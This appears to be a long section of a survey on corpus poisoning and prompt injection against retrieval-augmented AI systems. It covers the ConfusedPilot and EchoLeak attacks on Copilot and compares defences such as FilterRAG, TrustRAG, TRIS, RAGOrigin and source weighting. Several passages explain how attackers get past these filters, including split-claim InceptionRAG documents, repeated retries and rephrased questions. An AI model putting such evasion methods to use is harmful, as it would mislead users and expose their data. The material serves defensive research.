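*ConfusedPilot* (2024), by RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and the company Symmetry Systems, demonstrated the problem in Copilot. The name refers to the "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less. In the researchers' tests, a person with permission to add documents to a shared folder could corrupt the answers that other employees received, for example about sales. The researchers also showed that Copilot could expose information from copies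 it had stored during retrieval, even when the original document was no longer available.

This was a demonstration rather than an attack on a real company, so it shows only what an insider could do. A company would find a real attack hard to detect because the false answer would cite an internal file, which employees have more reason to trust than a stranger's web page. Someone could then repeat the mistake in a report saved to the same folder, where the assistant may retrieve it as a second source.

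EchoLeak, a flaw in the same product, exposed Copilot to indirect prompt injection from outside the company. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail that might later cause Copilot to disclose information it had access to, even if the employee clicked on nothing. The danger was stolen data rather than a false answer. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft early in 2025 and published their findings that June.

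Microsoft listed EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers before the researchers published, so customers did not have to install anything, and said it knew of no affected customers. Microsoft could do this because the flaw was in a product it controlled. The companies behind the answer engines have no equivalent fix for a false support number, which can reappear on a new page as soon as they remove the old one.

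## Tests of defences that filter, detect or trace poisoned documents

An operator who cannot keep false documents out of the corpus can still try to filter them out before the generator uses them. Filters look for features that poisoned passages tend to have and ordinary ones lack. Many of these features, such as garbled wording or near-identical copies, are side effects of how attackers have written so far, so an attacker who learns about the filter can often evade it by writing differently.

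### Odd wording

Perplexity filters, which remove text to which a language model assigns low probability, failed against the Cornell team's fluent recommendations. Results are mixed against attacks that swap words to raise a passage's ranking, although the filters ought to do better there. Filtering requires one pass of each passage through a language model.

Fang and colleagues benchmarked 13 attacks and seven defences. In their test on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, a perplexity filter lowered the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 62% to 60%. It lowered the success rate of the white-box version, whose swapped words should be easier to spot, only from 64% to 63%.

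The choice of threshold may be part of the problem. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) set the threshold of a perplexity filter at the highest perplexity among 1,000 clean texts, so that it would rarely remove genuine ones. On Natural Questions, the filter missed almost every poisoned text from all nine attacks they tried. On HotpotQA, it caught at least 99% of the poisoned texts from three of the same attacks, but none from black-box PoisonedRAG. Perhaps the Natural Questions sample included one very odd but genuine text, such as a raw table, which set the threshold too high.

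### Near-duplicate passages

Passages written for one question from the same template, like PoisonedRAG's, have vectors that form a tight cluster, as *SeCon-RAG* (2025) explains.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for such clusters by sorting passages into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by their distance from each group's centre. Before deleting a suspicious group, TrustRAG checks how much wording its passages share. If the group contains one poisoned passage and some clean ones, the overlap is low and TrustRAG keeps the whole group.

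A lone poisoned passage therefore gets through this stage by design, and a second stage has to deal with it. The generator writes what it can about the question without any documents, compares this text with the passages, and discards passages that conflict or are irrelevant. It then answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable. This adds about two model calls per question.

The table gives PoisonedRAG's success rates, in per cent, with one poisoned passage per question and Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, as the generator.

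| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 68 | 43 |
| Clustering only | 40 | 54 | 44 |
| Both stages | 11 | 13 | 12 |

Almost all the protection came from the second stage. On clean documents, the full system was exactly as accurate as the undefended one on all three question sets, but the questions made this easier. Mistral Nemo answered 70% of the Natural Questions correctly without documents and 69% with them, so a defence that falls back on the model's memory would lose little accuracy on that set. Questions about events after the model's training would be a harder test.

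Fang and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG held all 13 attacks to success rates of 6% or less. One attack, Phantom, failed to get its passages retrieved even without a defence, so testing against it is close to testing on clean documents. In that test, TrustRAG lowered accuracy from 99% to 82%, while the perplexity filter lowered it only to 96%.

### Unusual influence on the answer

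Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reason that words from the question and the attacker's answer should fill an unusually large share of a poisoned passage, which needs the first to be retrieved and the second to mislead the generator. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage separately, then computes

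density(d) = Σ count(w, d) / unique(d)

The sum runs over the words w in passage d that match a word in the question or in the small model's answer. Two words match if their meanings are close enough. The term count(w, d) is how often w appears in the passage, and unique(d) is the number of different words in the passage. By default, the filter removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more.

Suppose a system retrieves five passages for the question "Who is the chief executive of OpenAI?" and two of them are poisoned. The example below follows FilterRAG's steps with invented word counts.

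| Passage | Small model's answer | Matching words | Different words | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned: the question, then a news item about Tim Cook joining OpenAI | Tim Cook | 21 | 33 | 0.64 | Removed |
| Poisoned: the question, then a profile of Cook as OpenAI's chief | Tim Cook | 18 | 30 | 0.60 | Removed |
| Clean: a history of OpenAI | Sam Altman | 12 | 75 | 0.16 | Kept |
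| Clean: an article on OpenAI's products | None | 9 | 70 | 0.13 | Kept |
| Clean: a short staff page | Sam Altman | 9 | 25 | 0.36 | Removed |

The generator receives only the history and the product article and answers "Sam Altman". FilterRAG normally retrieves more candidates than the generator needs, so that enough remain after filtering.

The method's weakness is that a short, direct, true answer looks much like a poisoned one, as the staff page shows. Raising the threshold to 0.4 would keep the page but also let an attacker get a false passage through with less filler. Edemacu and colleagues also built a version that replaces the fixed threshold with a classifier trained on density, perplexity and two other features.

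*InceptionRAG* reports tests in which two of ten passages were poisoned. FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32.3% to 3.4% on Natural Questions and from 76.2% to 11.6% on HotpotQA, but only from 51.3% to 37.0% on MS MARCO. Edemacu and colleagues describe the filtered system's performance as close to that of ordinary RAG. The filter adds one call to the small model for every candidate passage.

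Other filters measure each passage's influence inside the model. As a model writes, it gives each token in its prompt a weight, called attention, and a passage that determines the answer may receive an abnormally large share. AVFilter removes passages with this pattern. In the same tests, it roughly halved PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions, to 16.7%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, calculate influence more directly. Their method, TRACE, scores each token of a passage by

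influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x₁ … xₙ) ‖

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i and y is a stock phrase that introduces an answer. The gradient ∇ with respect to xᵢ measures how much a small change to that vector would change the probability of y. TRACE collects the most influential words in each passage, ignoring common words and those in the question, and keeps the phrases that recur across passages. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of y and raises an alarm if influential words recur again.

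With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88.1% of poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean ones, averaged over three models and three question sets. The study also reports detection above 90% and false alarms below 10%, but with different settings for each. The check took just over a second per question with Llama-3.1-8B and about nine seconds with Qwen-3.5-4B.

TRACE cannot distinguish poisoned passages that agree with each other from genuine ones that do. On 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, its false-alarm rate rose to 39.2%. It also needs the same words to recur in several passages, so it should miss a single poisoned document. Operators can run it only on models whose parameters they can access.

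### Three layers of checks

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks on the 50 passages that the retriever returns:

1. A second encoder converts the passages into new vectors, K-means sorts them into three groups, and TRIS keeps the largest group.
2. TRIS compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and removes passages that nearly repeat it.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, then judges each passage separately. TRIS removes a passage that clearly contradicts the model's answer, unless the passage gives evidence of a legitimate update, and keeps it if the model is unsure.

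The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rates, in per cent, on 100 Natural Questions queries with five poisoned passages each and GPT-3.5 as the generator.

| Checks in use | Black-box attack | White-box attack | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | about 74 | None |
| First only | 33 | 57 | 13 milliseconds |
| Second only | 4 | about 71 | 8 milliseconds |
| First and second | 3 | 53 | 12 milliseconds |
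| All three | 9 | 28 | 15 seconds |

The second check provides nearly all the protection against the black-box attack, by recognising a copied question. Adding the third check raised the attack's success rate from 3% to 9%, which the paper attributes to the language model rejecting clean passages phrased differently from its own answer. The paper recommends using the first two checks by default and the third only when those two disagree.

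Without an attack, the undefended system correctly answered 76% of the Natural Questions, 74% of the HotpotQA questions and 82% of the MS MARCO ones. With TRIS and under attack, it correctly answered 74%, 58% and 76%. The study calls the second set of figures "clean accuracy", but it does not give TRIS's accuracy on an unpoisoned collection. Attacks also succeeded most often on HotpotQA, 14% of the time, compared with 4% on MS MARCO. Most of those successful attacks used poisoned passages written in the style of a genuine Wikipedia article, with only the answer changed.

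When the system retrieves only five passages, TRIS fails and the attack succeeds 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering on so few passages. But TRIS also passes every passage to the generator when its checks reject them all, which may be a simpler explanation, since all five passages are probably poisoned.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Bin Munir and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that TRIS is in use and rephrases the question at the start of each passage. On average, 4.97 of the five passages still reached the top 50 in retrieval. The second check removed hardly any of them, and the attack's success rate with the first two checks rose from 3% to 32%. Running the third check on every question lowered the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

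A defence tested only on older attacks can look stronger than it is. PoisonedRAG copies the question into its poisoned documents because copying is easy and nobody was checking for it. A filter that recognises the copied question will score very well against PoisonedRAG, but the attack can also work without copying the question.

Many filters depend on at least one passage stating the false answer. The InceptionRAG attack, published in September 2026, avoids this by splitting the claim between two documents. For example, to make a system say that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, the attack uses one document that says Argentina won the football at the 2016 Olympics and another that says the same team won both the 2016 Olympics and the 2018 World Cup. Neither document states the false answer, but a model that reads both can infer it. The attack also adds short phrases that make the documents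 look authoritative and encourage the model to connect them.

The InceptionRAG attack succeeded on 88.0% of the Natural Questions targets when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the generator and two of the ten retrieved documents were planted. The table compares it with two older attacks under five defences. MIS removes passages that contradict the others, RAGForensics has a language model judge which passages are poisoned, and RAGDefender is another filter. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

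| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Embedded instruction | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 55.3 | 88.0 |
| AVFilter | 16.7 | 9.2 | 72.3 |
| FilterRAG | 3.4 | 0.3 | 40.6 |
| MIS | 20.1 | 31.0 | 56.5 |
| RAGForensics | 9.2 | 0.1 | 48.0 |
| RAGDefender | 1.0 | 20.1 | 28.9 |

An operator who had tested FilterRAG only on the two older attacks would expect attack success rates below 4%, about a tenth of InceptionRAG's rate. RAGDefender still stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and FilterRAG cut InceptionRAG's success rate on HotpotQA from 90.3% to 15.3%.

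The comparison also favours InceptionRAG because its attacker gets several tries. If the first version fails, the attacker tests other phrases on the target system, using up to 25 queries per question, and can search for phrases that get past a filter. Without these retries, the attack succeeded on 50.0% of the Natural Questions targets and only 22.0% of the MS MARCO ones. The split claim with no added phrases succeeded on 42.0% of the Natural Questions targets, not far above PoisonedRAG's 32.3%. Much of the gap in the table may therefore come from retries rather than stealth. A determined attacker could also retry, but limiting repeated queries might help more than the table suggests.

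The attack generally succeeded more often against larger models. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 88.0% of the time against Gemini and 46.0% against the much smaller Llama-2-7B, presumably because the smaller model often failed to connect the two documents.

*InceptionRAG* proposes its own defence, HODOR, which has the model answer from each document separately and then takes a majority vote. This consistently lowered the attack's success rate, because the model never reads the two halves of the claim together. For the same reason, it noticeably lowered accuracy on unattacked HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. Some of the mathematical guarantees for RAG rely on isolating documents in a similar way.

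The tests did not include TrustRAG or TRIS. Both compare passages with what the model learned in training, which could help if that includes who won the World Cup. But each document in the pair may look harmless or irrelevant on its own, so it is hard to predict whether either defence would work.

An operator can also weaken attacks by adding more correct documents, without having to detect the poisoned ones. Fang and colleagues found that most Natural Questions queries retrieved only one passage with the right answer. When they added more such passages, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%, and then to 3% with still more. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AK, which makes each planted passage as persuasive as possible, fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. This defence does not depend on how the attacker writes, but it only works on subjects for which correct documents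 exist.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its sources

Some poisoned documents will get past any of these filters. After a wrong answer, tracing tries to identify the documents that caused it so that the corpus owner can remove them. Tran and colleagues treat tracing as a separate stage of defence, alongside retrieval, reranking and generation.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) introduces RAGOrigin, a tracing method. It needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the corpus, but not the parameters of the retriever or the generator.

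RAGOrigin first narrows the search by ranking all the documents by similarity to the question and having the generator answer from each batch of five in turn. It stops once no more than half the batches tested so far have reproduced the wrong answer. For example, if all five poisoned documents are in the first batch, that batch reproduces the wrong answer and the second does not, so the search ends with ten suspects out of perhaps millions of documents.

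Each suspect u then gets a responsibility score:

RS(u) = ( ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u) ) / 3

ES is the document's similarity to the question according to the retriever. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the document, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the document and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then uses K-means to divide the suspect documents into two groups by average score, and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

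Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on nine attacks and five question sets, with five poisoned documents per question. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean documents among the suspects and missed fewer than 1% of the poisoned ones. After they deleted the flagged documents, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of its targets. Tracing took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 per wrong answer. The method adds no computation to ordinary questions, because it runs only after a complaint.

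RAGForensics, an older tracing method, did as well as RAGOrigin on attacks that plant a false answer but failed on those that make the system refuse to answer. After it had removed the documents it identified as poisoned, those attacks still succeeded on 68% to 93% of the Natural Questions targets. The planted documents contained instructions that misled the language model used to judge them. RAGOrigin avoids this problem by measuring probabilities instead of relying on a model's judgment.

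RAGOrigin's designers also attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. They added genuine text, poisoned text aimed at another question, or strings chosen to lower two of the three scores to the poisoned documents. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still missed essentially no poisoned documents and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean documents under suspicion. This is better evidence than a test on older attacks alone, although the designers wrote the new attacks themselves. InceptionRAG could be harder to trace because neither of its documents leads to the wrong answer alone, which should weaken the third score.

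RAGOrigin divides the suspected documents into two groups whatever caused the error, so it can flag unpoisoned documents when the model itself made the mistake. The main tests also assume that users report errors honestly. Someone who complained about a correct answer could cause RAGOrigin to flag the documents that support it, so a person should check the flagged documents before anyone deletes them.

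Tracing suits a shared company folder or an internal wiki, where the owner can delete a document or revert an edit, which protects everyone who asks later. A version history makes this easier by showing who changed the text and preserving the earlier version. Tracing is less useful to the company behind an answer engine, which can drop a page from its own index but cannot edit the page itself. Tracing also depends on someone noticing the wrong answer and reporting it.

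## Source weighting: methods, tests and failures

Filters that inspect a passage's wording can fail once attackers write differently. Source weighting instead gives each document more or less influence on the answer according to how reliable its source appears to be. This adds a term for source reliability, which the basic retrieval formulas lack.

Models already favour some publishers without being instructed to, but those preferences are hidden in their parameters. An operator can read and change an explicit weight, but still has to choose the right value and decide whether to apply it to a website, an author, a single claim or a single edit.

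### A weight in the ranking

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type of source:

score(q, d) = σ(E(q), E(d)) · λ(s)

Here s is the type of source that d comes from, and λ(s) is its prior, a reliability value chosen in advance. The prior is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated pages, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

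Suppose someone asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and the system finds three pages. The numbers here are invented.

| Page | Similarity | Source prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned forum post | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Correct page from a health agency | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Encyclopedia article, vandalised an hour ago | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

On similarity alone, both poisoned pages would rank above the agency's. The weights move the forum post to the bottom, but the vandalised article still ranks first. Its weight of 0.9 reflects the encyclopedia's usual accuracy, and it applies in full to the vandal's sentence because weights are set for the whole site rather than for each edit.

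Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their priors on 120 health documents, ten of them written to mislead and labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. For each of ten questions, the system fetched the 15 most similar documents and kept the five with the highest weighted scores. The share of relevant documents among the five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the share of misleading ones fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28. The misleading share fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two.

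These two results are strange together, because every poisoned document had a low prior. If the study counted poisoned documents as irrelevant, and both figures come from the same searches, then other irrelevant documents took up 20% of the places before weighting and none afterwards. Nearly all the gain would then have come from removing harmless off-topic text. The poisoned documents were on topic, and the collection was so small that it may have had too few good documents to replace them.

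### A weight in the vote

A system can also let its sources vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built RA-RAG, which searches each source separately, has the model write one answer per source, and picks

ŷ = argmax Σ vᵢ · 1[ŷᵢ = u]

The sum runs over the sources, ŷᵢ is the answer from source i, and vᵢ is that source's weight. The system chooses the candidate answer u whose sources have the greatest total weight. If all the weights are equal, this is an ordinary majority vote. A source can be a whole news site or a single social media account, so the method could in principle give different Reddit users different weights.

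RA-RAG estimates the weights without anyone checking facts by hand:

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the sources vote on a set of test questions.
2. Each source's reliability, ŵᵢ, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones.
3. The new weight is vᵢ = N · ŵᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources. The sources vote again with these weights, and the process repeats until the weights settle.

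With nine sources, a source that matches the winning answers 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1. A source that matches them 10% of the time gets −0.1, so its support counts slightly against an answer.

Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, some truthful 90% of the time and the others only 10%. Majority voting became much less accurate with more than four bad sources, while RA-RAG stayed accurate with as many as seven, the most they tested. That result probably depends on the bad sources giving different wrong answers, because seven sources repeating the same lie would win the vote and therefore receive high weights.

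Querying every source would be slow, so RA-RAG queries only the four most reliable sources that have relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the amount of text processed by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The team also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X by checking their claims against Google News results. The estimates were 0.175 and 0.539 for the politicians (true values 0.165 and 0.606) and 0.660 for the news account (true value 0.738). The system judged individual claims less accurately for the news account (79.5%, compared with over 93% for each politician), because few other sources had covered such recent events.

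*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses search rank as the sign of reliability. The model answers from each page separately, and a second model marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other. The system then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. In the paper's example, two of five pages are corrupted, and pages 1, 2 and 3 tie with pages 1, 2 and 5 for the largest set. The system keeps pages 1, 2 and 3 because page 3 ranks above page 5.

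Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades defending their rankings against manipulation. This gives search rankings an advantage over a table of invented priors. But a popular Reddit thread can also rank highly, and its ranking predates the latest comment added by a stranger.

### When sources copy one another

Agreement between sources is good evidence only when the sources are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that researchers in other fields knew this long before RAG. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) gave a small example of how badly a vote among sources can go wrong in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*.

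Five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source A gets all five right, B gets three right and C gets two. D copies C exactly, and E copies C with one change. A majority vote among A, B and C gets four employers right and ties on the fifth. Adding D and E makes the vote wrong about three.

Applying RA-RAG's formula to this example makes matters worse:

| Source | True accuracy | Estimated reliability | Weight |
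|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | 1 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| C | 40% | 100% | 4 |
| D, a copy of C | 40% | 100% | 4 |
| E, an altered copy of C | 20% | 80% | 3 |

The only perfect source now has a quarter of the weight of a poor one. A second vote produces the same winners by larger margins, so the weights stop changing. Without D and E, the same steps would give A the highest weight, break the tie in its favour and identify all five employers correctly, provided the first count skipped the tied question.

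Berti-Equille and colleagues suggest detecting copying between sources by looking for shared mistakes. Accurate sources agree even without copying, but there are many ways to be wrong, so when two sources make the same errors, copying is likely. Comparing texts failed on the reworded news reports in Metales and colleagues' test. Looking for shared mistakes has an advantage there, because rewording a false report does not change the false fact in it.

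*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared errors fails to detect copying when the copied source is good, presumably because there are few errors to share. Copying can also pass through several sites. Counting shared errors requires knowing which claims are false, so these methods alternate between estimating which claims are true and which sources copy. An attacker who sets up ten new sites with one false claim on each would leave very few errors to compare.

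*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tested a group of sources that always agreed with one another by making generic statements. Majority scoring rated this group the most reliable, while the paper's own method, a form of peer prediction, rated it very low. Peer prediction generally rewards agreement that is specific to a question, and generic statements produce the same agreement on every question. Sources that coordinated a different lie for each question might still score well.

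Another approach is to record where each claim came from. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows from Islamic scholarship, which judges a report by the people who passed it on. Its system raises a claim's grade only when an independent chain of sources supports it. In eight control cases, including one where two sources drew on the same original, the system correctly left the grade unchanged. The rule is sound, but it requires a record of which sources drew on which others, and most web pages do not provide one.

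### Spreading a few human ratings

People's ratings offer a way out of relying on agreement alone, but nobody can rate every document. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore spread a few ratings through a network of related documents. Their system, TrustPropRAG, links documents that support each other or share a source, and marks pairs that contradict each other. It then finds the trust scores τ, between 0 and 1, that minimise

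Σ₊ wᵢⱼ (τᵢ − τⱼ)² + Σ₋ wᵢⱼ (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² + Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)²

The first sum covers supporting pairs and pulls their scores together. The second covers contradicting pairs and pushes one score down as the other goes up. The last covers rated documents, where yᵢ is close to 1 for a good rating and close to 0 for a bad one. The weight wᵢⱼ is the confidence in each link. If someone rates a document as reliable, the documents that contradict it lose trust, and so do the documents that support the contradicting ones.

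The system ranks documents by adding 60% of the trust score to 40% of the similarity score. With simulated ratings on 30% of documents, the share of factual documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the question set and retriever. In a separate comparison, the ratings alone raised this share from 51% to 62%, and spreading them to other documents raised it to 92%. Answers still improved when 40% of the ratings were wrong.

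Part of this success comes from how the test was built. Two of the three question sets came without source names, so Li and Chen invented sources, and no invented source held both true and false documents. Once somebody rated one document from a source, the rest were easy to classify as true or false. Wikipedia and Reddit each hold both kinds. Without the source links, the 92% fell to 79%, still well above 62%.

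The wrong ratings were also random, whereas an attacker would give high ratings to the planted documents and low ratings to documents that contradict them. Comparing every pair of documents took 10 to 18 minutes in collections of 805 to 1,037 documents. At the same speed per pair, a million documents would take about 30 years, so a large system would have to compare only the pairs most likely to be related.

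### Weights inside the model

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that putting each document's credibility score in the prompt is an unreliable way to weight sources. They gave models news questions along with real and fake articles, and labelled each article's credibility as high, medium or low. The labels raised ChatGPT's score from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%.

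They then trained models on about 15,000 examples with such labels. For each example, GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation that took the labels into account and led to the correct answer. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 61.3% on the news questions after this training, while the instruction-following version without it scored 31.5% with the same labels. The training labels reflected each document's relevance, not its publisher's trustworthiness. The models seem to have learned to follow a label whatever it stands for, which is useful only if the labels are right.

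Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, change the model's attention instead, with no retraining. Many separate units called heads calculate this weighting, 1,024 of them in Llama3-8B. CrAM first rescales the credibility scores:

s̄ = (s − min) / (max − min)

CrAM then multiplies the attention on each document by that document's score, s̄, but only in the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find those heads, the team took 100 questions with a planted document, hid the document from one head at a time, and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. With perfect scores, Llama3-8B answered 36.9% of the Natural Questions correctly when CrAM adjusted only the selected heads, and 22.4% when it adjusted all of them.

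The rescaling formula always gives the lowest-scoring document a value of 0, even if the document is good. If five documents scored 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10, the first would get no attention in the selected heads.

With "perfect scores", meaning that the researchers gave every real document 10 and every planted one 1, CrAM reached 36.9%. When GPT-3.5 assigned the scores, CrAM reached 30.7%, compared with 26.6% for excluding the documents that GPT-3.5 scored poorly and 16.0% for doing nothing. Across three models and two question sets, CrAM beat exclusion by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having decent scores, and much less from how CrAM uses them.

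### Scoring one fact at a time

A document can be mostly true and wrong about one thing. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, published in August, break documents into single facts such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934", and score each one:

R = α · relevance + (1 − α) · credibility

They set α to 0.4, so credibility counts for slightly more than relevance. If both range from 0 to 1, a planted fact with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2 scores 0.48, while a true fact with a relevance of 0.7 and a credibility of 0.9 scores 0.82.

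The system then builds chains of facts. It picks the best-scoring facts, and a language model chooses which to add to the chain or judges the chain complete. Each chain's confidence is the product of the probabilities of these choices. In one test, the question is which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use under a handshake deal between Leo Harris and Walt Disney. A planted document claims that the deal was about Mickey Mouse, but the winning chain links Harris's deal to Donald Duck and Donald Duck to 1934.

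The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with Llama3-8B as the generator and one planted document per question. "Exclusion" again means leaving out documents with low scores.

| Question set | No defence | Exclusion, scores from a model | ReliableRAG, scores from a model | ReliableRAG, perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 19.3 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 53.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12.5 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 45.4 |
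| MuSiQue | 3.3 | 15.3 | 19.5 | 29.1 |

With perfect scores, ReliableRAG did better than an undefended system given no planted documents, which answered 49.9% of the HotpotQA questions. It lost 10 to 16 points when a model supplied the scores, and was then only slightly ahead of exclusion on HotpotQA. A second version, which uses the facts to choose whole documents for the generator, dropped from 55.1% to 32.3% on HotpotQA and fell behind exclusion. An operator will never have perfect scores, since anyone who had them would already know which documents were planted.

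GLM-4-Flash, the model that assigned the scores, ranked a random real document above a random planted one about 86% of the time. For single facts the figure was only 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 67% somewhat understates the model's accuracy, because the test counted true facts in planted documents as planted. In a simplified version of the system without chains, replacing GLM-4-Flash with a stronger model raised the HotpotQA result from 34.4% to 41.3%, so better scoring should recover some of the loss.

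Another weakness, which a better model would not fix, is that the prompt has the model rate each fact from its own knowledge and does not mention who published it. The model would treat a newly appointed chief executive as an error, and might accept a lie about a company it has never encountered. People use retrieval for exactly these kinds of recent or unfamiliar facts. A publisher's track record could help because it is evidence about claims the model cannot check from memory.

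### Weighing the edit as well as the site

The vandalised encyclopedia article won in the earlier example because it inherited the site's prior. A system that can read the page's history could multiply by one more number, the trust in the particular edit:

score = similarity × site prior × edit trust

If a new account made the edit an hour ago and nobody has reviewed it, the edit might get a trust of 0.3. The article's score then drops from 0.83 to 0.25, below the health agency's score. Better still, the system could keep the article but use the last version before the edit.

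WikiTrust, an early model for source weighting, used a reputation system that Thomas Adler and Luca de Alfaro of the University of California, Santa Cruz, published in 2007. Editors gained reputation when later editors kept their changes and lost it when later editors undid them. On the Italian and French Wikipedias, changes by editors with a low reputation were more likely than average to be poor and to be undone.

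WikiTrust then used these reputations to give every word a trust value, and coloured doubtful words orange for readers. New words started with only part of their author's reputation, so even a respected editor could not create fully trusted text alone. When a later editor with a higher reputation r saved the page and left a word in place, the word's trust t rose. In simplified form:

t′ = t + c · (r − t)

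If c were 0.5, for example, the trust of a newcomer's sentence would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 after an edit by someone with a reputation of 0.8, and to 0.65 after a second such edit.

The age of an edit is a useful signal because other people have had more time to object to older text. But favouring older text penalises honest updates. When a company replaces its chief executive, the correct name is the newest text on the page, and a system that prefers old text would keep naming the predecessor. A record of human review helps because the system can trust a reviewed edit immediately. The German Wikipedia already shows most readers the latest reviewed version by default, and an answer engine could use that version.

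These weighting methods would not have caught Zhemao's invented Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia, because the text was old, other editors had left it alone, and its author had a long record of edits that nobody undid. Text on an obscure subject may survive only because nobody has checked it.

Edit trust is also unproven in RAG, because the tests of source weighting described above all used fixed documents without an edit history. Wikipedia and many company wikis publish the data needed to test it. Reddit provides less of this data, although an account's age and record could serve a similar purpose.

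### Impostors, specialists and newcomers

Source weighting depends on identifying the source correctly. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave poisoned documents the labels of better sources, the priors suppressed those documents less well. An operator can reduce this risk by identifying the source from the web address rather than the page's content. This should stop a page that copies a newspaper's design from getting the newspaper's weight, but it does not protect against someone who buys a lapsed domain with a good record or breaks into a trusted account. Hwang and colleagues mention hacked accounts as a danger for their method, which updates its weights only periodically.

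Reliability also varies by topic. Berti-Equille and colleagues distinguish specialist sources, which are accurate about a small field, from generalists, which cover far more but may be out of date. A single weight per source can't reflect this difference, and a separate weight for each topic requires much more data. Hwang and colleagues estimated reliability from 200 questions, of which each simulated source answered about 60%, or 120. If a source is right 80% of the time, 120 answers are enough to estimate its reliability within about 7 points. Split evenly across ten topics, that is 12 answers per topic and a margin of about 23 points, which is too wide to tell a good source from a mediocre one.

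Low weights for user-generated pages could waste what ordinary people know, but less than blocking all such pages would, because a page with a low weight can still be used when nothing better answers the question. Suppose each page's score is its similarity to the question multiplied by a prior for its source. A customer's post on how to cancel a subscription, with a similarity of 0.92 and a prior of 0.4, would score 0.37. It would still rank above a vague company help page with a similarity of 0.35 and a prior of 0.9, which would score 0.32.

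The same leniency lets a planted page through when it is the only page on its subject, because a low prior only lowers a page's rank relative to other pages. For subjects with few sources, a system would also need a minimum score below which it declines to answer, or at least tells the user that its only evidence is one unknown website.

Source weighting can also underrate new sites. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give unknown sources a prior of 0.35, below even user-generated pages. A new local newspaper would start with that score, however careful its reporters were. Estimating reliability from agreement doesn't solve this, because the first outlet to report a true story either contradicts other sources or has none to confirm it. The X account that Hwang and colleagues underrated was a breaking-news account.

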